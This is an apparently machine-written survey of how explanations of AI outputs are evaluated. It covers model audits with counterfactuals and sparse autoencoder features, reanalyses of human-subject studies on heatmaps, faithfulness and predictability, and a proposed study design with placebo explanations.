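In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how much explanations can help an auditor find out whether a hidden model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as an applicant's postcode. The auditor sends inputs to the model's owner and receives an output and an explanation for each.

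Suppose a bank approves anyone for whom 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 25, with everything measured in points. An auditor knows that the model adds up weighted features but doesn't know the weights. She submits an applicant with no income or savings and asks for a counterfactual explanation, here the most similar applicant whom the bank would approve. That applicant has 3 points of income, 4 points of savings and the same postcode. If postcode had any weight, the most similar approved applicant would have had a slightly different one, so the auditor can tell from this one explanation that the model ignores postcode.

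Without explanations, the auditor could submit pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. If the postcode changed the decision in 1% of pairs, the auditor would need about 300 random pairs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one where it did.

Other formats, such as anchors, help less. An anchor explanation gives a region around the input in which the output stays the same. In the worst case, it adds nothing because the auditor could already have inferred the output at every point in the region. In experiments, though, typical anchors reduced the number of questions the auditor had to ask. All these results assume that the model's owner answers truthfully.

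In these cases, explanations let the auditor ask fewer questions, but enough outputs would eventually reveal the same fact. Other facts may never show in the outputs. For example, two models trained on different data could answer every question identically, and only something that depends on their internal workings could then distinguish them.

### An audit with sparse autoencoder features

Guo and colleagues demonstrated an audit of this kind. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments. For each test comment, they chose one of the two models at random and had it continue the comment. The auditor had to decide whether the continuation came from the model trained on toxic comments.

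The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, which broke the model's activations into 8,192 features. The language model Qwen3-14B wrote a short description of each feature based on texts that activated it. Qwen3-14B also stood in for the human auditor and was given either descriptions of one to five important features or no descriptions.

The features raised Qwen's accuracy by at most four percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from the prompt's wording, because only the prompt with the features began by telling Qwen that it was a security analyst examining a model for harmfulness. Each verdict was also based on a single continuation, whereas a real auditor could question the same model many times. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from similar features, but their models had no planted difference to find.

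The definition of theoretic value also needs to change for an audit. A random draw decided which model continued each comment, so the comment alone gives no information about the state. If the two models were equally likely, the benchmark with the input would be 0.5, the same as guessing. A useful benchmark for an audit must also include the model's output and the explanation.

### Real and random highlights

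Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with human participants. In the first, Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, had people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written for pay by someone posing as a guest. Some people also saw a classifier's answer, and some of those saw a heatmap that highlighted the ten words with the most weight in it. About 80 people took part in each condition:

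| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and the AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The same, with two similar reviews as examples | 69.7% |
| The same, with a heatmap instead of examples | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Another group saw heatmaps that highlighted random words. According to the reanalysis, real heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 over the AI's answer alone, and random ones raised it by 0.07. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which words the heatmap highlighted.

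A likely reason is that any heatmap made the AI more convincing. The AI was right 87% of the time, so following it more often made people more accurate, whether or not they learned anything from the highlights. They followed it 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. Lai and Tan take this difference as a sign that people understood something in the real highlights. But if agreement had risen equally for right and wrong answers, the extra 5.3 points would have raised accuracy by about 4 points, enough to account for the whole difference between 0.07 and 0.10. With real heatmaps, people also weren't significantly more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong.

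For a yes-or-no task, the effect of pure persuasion is easy to calculate. If an explanation makes people adopt the AI's answer in a random share of the cases where they would have disagreed with it, then:

change in accuracy = share of disagreements that become agreements × (AI's accuracy − people's accuracy without the explanation)

In the hotel experiment, the difference in accuracy was 0.25 (0.87 − 0.62). Random heatmaps would produce their gain of 0.07 if they persuaded people in about 28% of disagreements.

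The second reanalysed experiment provides a rough check. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, already 5 points better than the AI. If highlights made people switch to the AI's answer in the same 28% of disagreements, accuracy should fall by 0.28 × 0.05, or about 1.4 points. With highlights supporting the AI's answer, accuracy was about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

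On the beer reviews, highlighting passages that supported the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as would be expected if the highlights persuaded people to accept the answer. Accuracy was about the same when an expert chose the passages instead of the AI, so better explanations didn't clearly help either. The reanalysis also found that explanations added almost nothing in this experiment.

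Comparing the two experiments suggests that the same kind of explanation can look effective with one AI and useless with another, without informing anyone in either case. The comparison is imperfect, because only the beer and book reviewers saw the AI's confidence. To tell whether explanations inform people, experiments need a group that sees random explanations, and ideally an AI that is no more accurate than its users.

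### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) claims that explanations improve decisions made with AI advice only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Its standard for success is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

Their main example is a maze for which an AI says there is a way through and draws the path. Following the path is much quicker than finding it, so a user can accept the answer when the path works and search for another when it doesn't. This check is useful even though a faulty path doesn't prove that no path exists. Suppose a user solves 80% of problems alone, and the AI solves only 10% but always provides an explanation that shows whether its answer is right. Together they would solve 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%.

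Highlighted words in a review don't allow such a check, because the highlighted sentence may praise a film's special effects while the rest of the review ends by calling the film terrible. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, however, lets a user verify where Einstein was born. Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, since a user can follow a path through a maze however the AI found it.

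One paper classified 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

This pattern supports the claim, but Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves, when the results were already public. Their standard is also stricter than effectiveness. The hotel heatmaps raised people's accuracy by about ten points, but they count as a failure because people reached only 72.5%, while the AI alone reached 87%. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI help usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with or without explanations.

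Guo and colleagues reply that only an uninformed user needs direct information about the answer. Other users can compare the AI's reasons with what they already know. For example, a physician who sees that an AI diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung can discount the diagnosis, even though the explanation doesn't show whether the patient has cancer.

Fok and Weld use nearly the same example and agree that explanations can sometimes expose an error in this way. They expect this to be rare because an AI is often wrong for plausible reasons. An AI can also be right for bad reasons, which may lead a user to reject a correct answer. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how often users know enough to spot a bad reason, which can't be determined from either theory.

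The maze also fits the proof about ideal reasoners. Anyone who has the maze could in principle find the path, so drawing the path adds no information. It helps because people can check a path faster than they can find one. They limit their claim to advice on individual decisions and say that explanations may be better suited to audits and debugging.

### Limits and forecasts

Researchers can't use the theoretic value to predict which explanation will work, because its formula includes nothing about the explanation. For the hotel reviews, the value is the same for real heatmaps, random heatmaps and a blank screen. Researchers can use it to identify decisions where better use of the available information would barely matter, which might save them from running an expensive study.

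In practice, the benchmark isn't a strict limit either. Every hotel review is different, so a reasoner who had seen each one with its label would know the answers. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar reviews and calculate the benchmark from the groups. People read the complete reviews and could use details that the grouping removes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people might then score above the benchmark, and recommend showing participants the same simplified information that the benchmark uses.

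The human-complementary value comes closer to a forecast because it accounts for what people already do. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a preregistered experiment on house prices. The researchers built two AIs with average errors of about 14%. One used four features that people could understand and two whose names and scales they had disguised. The other used only the first four. An ideal reasoner who already had people's estimates would reduce the error by 4.61 percentage points with the first AI's predictions and by 2.00 with the second's.

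Each of 421 people then estimated prices, first alone and again with one of the AIs. The first AI reduced their error by 6.24 points and the second by 5.96. The order was as predicted, but the difference between the two reductions was about a tenth of the calculated difference, and the 95% intervals overlapped. Both reductions were larger than calculated, presumably because people hadn't made the best use of even their own information.

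The researchers also used the calculation to design an explanation. It showed SHAP scores and highlighted the features that gave the AI information missing from people's estimates. With the first AI, the highlighted version reduced error by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 for SHAP scores alone and 5.96 for no explanation. People could not verify a house price from these highlights, so the result is some evidence against the claim that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's answer, at least if explanations are judged by their effectiveness.

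With the second AI, however, the highlighted version reduced error by only 5.31 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the published averages imply that in the other two conditions the second AI reduced error by about 6.3 points and the first by 5.9. The second AI, which had less to add, may therefore have helped slightly more than the first, except when highlights directed people to the first AI's extra information. The researchers created that extra information deliberately, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

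People can also fail to use the information available to them. The same work reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%.

Forecasting an explanation's effect requires replacing the ideal reasoner in the calculation with a model of the user. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that anyone who proposes an explanation method should supply such a model, but they only sketch their own models of misinformed and misoptimising users. A trained learner of the kind used in SimEvals isn't a user model, because it estimates how much information an explanation contains rather than how people would use it.

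In the biopsy example, whether an explanation helps depends on the user model, even when the explanation and all the benchmarks stay the same. Suppose physicians without an explanation order biopsies for a random half of their patients, which gives an average score of 0.45. If the explanation leads them to order biopsies for 90% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group, the average rises to 0.53. If it alarms them into ordering biopsies for everyone in the high-risk group and 80% of the low-risk group, the average falls slightly, to 0.44.

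## Do different measures of effectiveness agree across tasks?

In the biopsy example, every decision has a score, so an evaluator could measure directly whether an explanation helped the physicians. Real decisions are slow and expensive to score, so evaluators often measure something easier, such as satisfaction or the accuracy of users' predictions, and assume that improving it will lead to better decisions.

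### What each measure records

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computed faithfulness | How closely an explanation matches what drove the AI's output, according to a formula | No user takes part, and different formulas can disagree |
| Ratings | How satisfied users are, or how well they think they can predict the AI | A change of display can raise ratings without improving performance |
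| Forward simulation | How often users predict the AI's output | Users can score well by reading the output off the explanation or by assuming that the AI is right |
| Counterfactual simulation | How often users predict the effect of a changed input, or find a change that alters the output | The result depends on which changes the evaluator allows |
| Error detection | How often users reject the AI's wrong answers | A user who rejects every answer detects every error |
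| Decision quality | How good users' final decisions are | An explanation that only persuades people will raise it if the AI is more accurate than they are |

If all these measures ranked explanations in the same order, an evaluator could use computed faithfulness, which is the easiest to measure because it needs no participants.

### Does a more faithful explanation help more?

One common way to measure the faithfulness of a saliency map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and record how far the AI's confidence falls. Another is to check how well the map overlaps an outline of the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a new kind of saliency map, describes a weakness in each. Removing pixels produces images unlike any the AI was trained on, which alone may lower its confidence. And if a classifier relies on the background, even a perfectly accurate map will overlap the object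 poorly. The paper therefore also tests whether the map changes when the AI's internal weights are scrambled. A map that hardly changes can't be showing how the AI works, even if it scored well on the other two tests.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems by simulating a classifier whose correct explanation they knew. Each input was a jagged line of 200 points, with a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) somewhere among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked where this feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants couldn't read the answer off it. To make the heatmap less correct, the researchers moved the marked region sideways until only part of it covered the feature.

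Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at one of four levels of correctness. They first predicted the classifier's output for 20 training lines, with feedback after each, and then for 20 new lines, with heatmaps but no feedback. Guessing would score 50%.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average test accuracy | Participants who could describe the classifier's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
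| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy fell unevenly as correctness declined. The first 15-point loss of correctness lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points, the second by 8 and the third by only 2. The first drop is uncertain, because the data are consistent with anything from a fall in accuracy of about 15 points to a rise of about 2.

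Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold, somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which heatmaps stop being useful. But a steady decline in people's accuracy would look much the same, because accuracy can't fall far below chance. At 70% correctness, people were only 4.4 points above chance, so the further 10-point drop that the test ruled out could hardly have happened anyway. If accuracy had kept falling at the average rate of the first two steps, it would have reached chance at about 61% correctness.

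Scores also varied widely between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. A faithful explanation therefore seems to have been necessary for a high score on this task, but it was not sufficient.

Some participants predicted well without understanding the classifier. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 could describe its rule, 9 described a wrong rule and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have known what to look for without being able to put it into words.

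Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their results don't show how much any of the heatmaps helped or hurt. The least correct ones may have taught people nothing, or may have drawn their attention away from the feature. Earlier experiments they review show that plainly wrong explanations can do harm. In one, incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. In another, on architectural styles, people still did worse after the AI's help had ended. It remains unclear whether the smaller differences in faithfulness between published explanation methods matter to users.

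### One method, three tasks

An earlier experiment compared real explanation methods and found little sign that the more faithful ones helped more. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed their checks for attention and cooperation. Each participant worked on one of three tasks:

- Predict whether a classifier will label an animal a husky or a wolf, when the classifier relies on the background, such as snow or grass.
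- Predict which of two plant families a classifier will assign to a leaf, when the families can't be told apart by leaf shape.
- Predict whether a classifier will label an animal a kit fox or a red fox, when it is wrong about half of the photographs.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw saliency maps from one of six methods while studying, but nobody saw maps while predicting. A control group saw placebo maps, which marked whatever stood out visually in the image and did not depend on the classifier.

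Colin and colleagues scored each method by dividing accuracy with its maps by accuracy without maps. The table instead gives effectiveness as the term is used here, in percentage points averaged over the three tests:

| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion | +13.3 | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.5 | +8.3 | −1.3 |
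| Gradient × input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | +4.0 | +9.6 | +0.1 |
| Placebo | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |

Grad-CAM was the most effective method on the huskies and wolves but had the worst result on the foxes. Plain gradients came last on the first task but second on the leaves. Each group had only about 30 people, so much of the order within the second and third columns could be due to chance. The differences between tasks are more reliable. Three methods clearly helped on each of the first two tasks, and none clearly helped on the foxes.

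Faithfulness did not explain these results. Colin and colleagues measured it by removing pixels, and where maps helped at all, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. They suggest that a saliency map shows which part of an image the classifier uses, but not which feature of that part. On the first task, a map that highlights snow is enough, because people can see that it is snow. On the fox task, a map might highlight the ears of both species without showing which difference in their shape matters. In support of this, methods helped less when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes.

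Later work has confirmed that the task matters. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. At least one comparison showed a benefit in 26 of those 47 studies, harm in 14 and no effect in 33. These counts are only a rough guide, because almost half of the 68 studies reported no statistical analysis of performance.

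The review also found that the same kind of map usually helped people judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answer, only when the AI was wrong, but usually helped them judge the image only when the AI was right. A single explanation, such as the map of the barn, can therefore improve forward simulation without improving decision quality, or the reverse, even when both are measured accurately.

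Results from simplified tasks may also not carry over to people's ordinary work. In an experiment described on AIhub, fraud analysts reviewed cases with explanations from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter. None of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions compared with the baseline.

### Preferring the less helpful explanation

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predictions, decisions and ratings directly. A simulated AI judged from photographs whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four meals it had identified as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

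In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the second, 65 people saw the AI's answers with explanations and made their own judgements about the food. Everyone used both kinds of explanation.

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share of people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Judging the food: share of people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
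| Judging the food: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. When they had to judge the food, they preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients, but the similar meals were much better at helping them notice the AI's mistakes. An evaluator who relied on preferences would have chosen the worse format for catching errors.

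Buçinca and colleagues conclude that tests in which people predict an AI's answers may not show how well they will decide with its help. The accuracy figures support this only in part. The two explanation formats tied when people predicted the AI, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between them when people judged the food. The prediction test didn't show the difference in how well people caught the AI's errors. Catching errors makes up a quarter of the decision score at this error rate. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same and the AI erred in fewer than about one case in six, the lists of ingredients would lead to higher overall decision accuracy.

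The prediction test was also weak. Participants were told the true fat content, so anyone who always assumed the AI was right would have scored about 75%, well above the actual average of 64%. The explanations may have made people less accurate, but this experiment had no comparison group without explanations. In the second experiment, which did have comparison groups, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone and 74% with both answers and explanations.

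Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to judge the food while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as had the people who predicted the AI's answers. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made participants pay more attention to the explanations. If so, the strategies in CoAX and CoXAM, which come from similar interviews, may describe users who are more careful than most.

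The same measures did not agree in experiments with the drink-drive app. People reported more satisfaction and trust with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, but both kinds improved their predictions of the app's answers equally. When people had to decide whether to drive, counterfactual explanations brought their decisions closer to the app's than causal ones did, which is good only when the app is right.

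General questions about satisfaction may reveal little about how well people can predict a system, so *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about how predictable a system seems. Users rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." To test the questionnaire, the researchers showed 200 people how a simple classifier had labelled 20 sentences about restaurants as positive or negative. Participants then predicted its labels for new sentences and filled in the questionnaire.

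Some people saw the classifier's word scores as a heatmap over the words, and others saw them as a bar chart. The classifier seemed more predictable to people who saw heatmaps, but their predictions were no more accurate. For two other groups, the researchers added random noise to the scores. This made people's predictions less accurate, but they didn't rate the classifier as less predictable.

Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and accuracy was only 0.05. Schuff and colleagues also found that higher ratings of predictability went with better predictions once they had allowed for trust and several other factors, while higher trust went with worse predictions. This suggests that the questionnaire measures something related to accuracy, but an evaluator could still learn almost nothing about accuracy from the ratings alone.

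Ratings may be least informative about poor explanations. In the study by Baer and colleagues, ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly near zero otherwise. With the least correct heatmaps, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's accuracy was barely better than chance. Similarly, GPT-4's self-explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. Ratings can still help predict whether people will choose to use an explanation.

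### Algorithms that people can predict without an explanation

Another approach is to ask which algorithms people can learn to predict at all. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can do so only if an algorithm has three properties:

- It is available, meaning that the idea behind it comes easily to mind in that setting. People readily think of likes when they see a social media feed, but not of commas.
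- It is compact, meaning that people can treat it as one idea. Likes, views and reposts can merge into "engagement", but a mixture of likes, toxicity and recency remains three separate things.
- It is aligned, meaning that the algorithm applies the idea as the person would. People agree about which post is newest, but they may disagree about which is funniest.

A model doesn't have to be simple for people to predict it. For example, a language model that ranks posts by writing quality is extremely complicated, but people can predict its rankings if they judge writing in a similar way.

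To test this, the researchers had 1,250 people each study a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants received no description of the algorithm. They practised predicting which of two posts it would rank higher with feedback, and then did the same for new pairs without feedback.

Average accuracy was 85% for the five algorithms with all three properties and 54% for the other 20. People predicted even the hardest of the five correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the easiest of the others. Having only one or two of the properties gave no detectable advantage. The researchers had preregistered the main prediction.

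These figures probably overstate how predictable the five algorithms would be in a real feed, because the test compared posts near the top of the ranking with posts near the bottom. The researchers also decided for themselves which properties each algorithm had. Alignment is close to the result it is meant to predict, since an algorithm is aligned if people who have the right idea would give the same answers. The finding that availability and compactness also matter is more informative. People did badly on an algorithm that ranked posts by their share of commas, even though anyone who knew the rule could apply it.

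People could also be right for the wrong reason. One participant scored 87% by choosing the post with fewer words, although the algorithm used a formula based on likes, reposts and views. The two rules happened to agree in this collection of posts. Such a participant would pass a forward simulation test but fail a counterfactual test that changed the length of a post, so the two tests can give different results.

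### Do the three properties predict effectiveness?

Participants in this experiment received no explanation, so it measured only their baseline score. They already scored 85% for an algorithm with all three properties, so an explanation could add at most 15 percentage points.

Popowski and colleagues' theory suggests where explanations might help, although they did not test any. If an algorithm lacks only availability, one sentence such as "posts with the most commas come first" could be enough. If that sentence raised accuracy from 54% to 85%, its effectiveness would be 31 percentage points. A non-compact algorithm would need a longer explanation, which people might not remember or be able to apply. No general description of an algorithm will help people predict any random noise in it.

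The results on saliency maps fit this account fairly well. Few people would expect a classifier to identify wolves by the snow, but a map can make them think of it, and "snow" is a single idea that they can apply to new photographs. For the foxes, the maps highlighted part of the image without suggesting an idea. However, this interpretation was made after the results were known, and someone could probably have explained different results in a similar way.

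The properties are less useful for predicting whether explanations help people detect errors. They describe an algorithm's behaviour as a whole, but detecting errors means spotting particular mistakes. ResNet-50 usually labels a barn as people would, but knowing that doesn't help anyone foresee which photograph it will mislabel as a flagpole. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that their theory would need to be extended to cover errors. The theory also doesn't cover decision quality, since a perfectly predictable algorithm can still give bad advice.

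### A study design

Since no single measure can replace the others, an evaluator should start from what users will actually do with the explanation. The following design avoids most of the problems described above:

1. State the task and how it will be scored. If users will make decisions, score their decisions. Predictions and ratings can be secondary measures.
2. Assign people at random to see no explanation, a placebo or the real explanation, and run all three groups at the same time. Everyone should see the same cases and the same outputs from the AI, unless the task is to predict those outputs.
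3. Make the placebo look like the real explanation but contain no information about the AI's reasons. It could be a map of whatever stands out in the image, or the real explanation of a different case.
4. Include enough cases where the AI is wrong to measure the effect on them separately.
5. If users will normally learn the correct answers, give them feedback during practice. Then test them on new cases without feedback, so that they can't keep learning during the test. Keep the explanations on screen only if users will have them in practice and they don't give away the answer.
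6. Before collecting data, register a forecast of the effect.

With three groups, an evaluator can divide the effect of an explanation into two parts:

effectiveness = (placebo − no explanation) + (real explanation − placebo)

The first part is the effect of seeing any explanation, which may make people pay more attention or trust the AI more. The second is the effect of the explanation's content. For Grad-CAM on the huskies and wolves, the two parts were −3.0 and +23.9 points, so the benefit came from the content of the maps. In the hotel-review experiment, by contrast, random heatmaps produced most of the benefit.

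Evaluators should report results separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. They can then estimate the overall effect at the error rate users will actually face:

overall effect = (1 − error rate) × effect when the AI is right + error rate × effect when the AI is wrong

This is the calculation that turned the barn experiment's gain of about five points into a loss at a lower error rate.

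Such studies need many participants. When planning theirs, Baer and colleagues assumed that accuracy scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 points. With that much variation, a study would need about 190 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. The standard deviation among people with fully correct heatmaps was 23.7 points, which would raise the number to about 350 per group.

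Experts are much harder to recruit in such numbers. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) compared two tools that explain warnings about possible security flaws in software. The 24 participants completed only 124 of the 240 planned decisions. They were right 46% of the time with one tool and 53% with the other, but this difference could easily be due to chance. These figures count "unsure" as a wrong answer, and they rise to 56% and 63% when those answers are left out. An evaluator should decide how to treat such answers before seeing the data.

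The registered forecast should give a number for each explanation, with separate numbers for cases where the AI is right and wrong. It should also include a simple rival, such as a forecast of no effect. The evaluator can then compare their errors:

improvement = 1 − (model's average squared error / rival's average squared error)

Suppose a user model forecasts a gain of 12 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 4 when it is right, and the measured effects are a gain of 8 and a loss of 6. The model's average squared error is (4² + 2²) / 2, or 10. A forecast of no effect has an average squared error of (8² + 6²) / 2, or 50. The model's improvement over that forecast is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect forecast and 0 would be no improvement.
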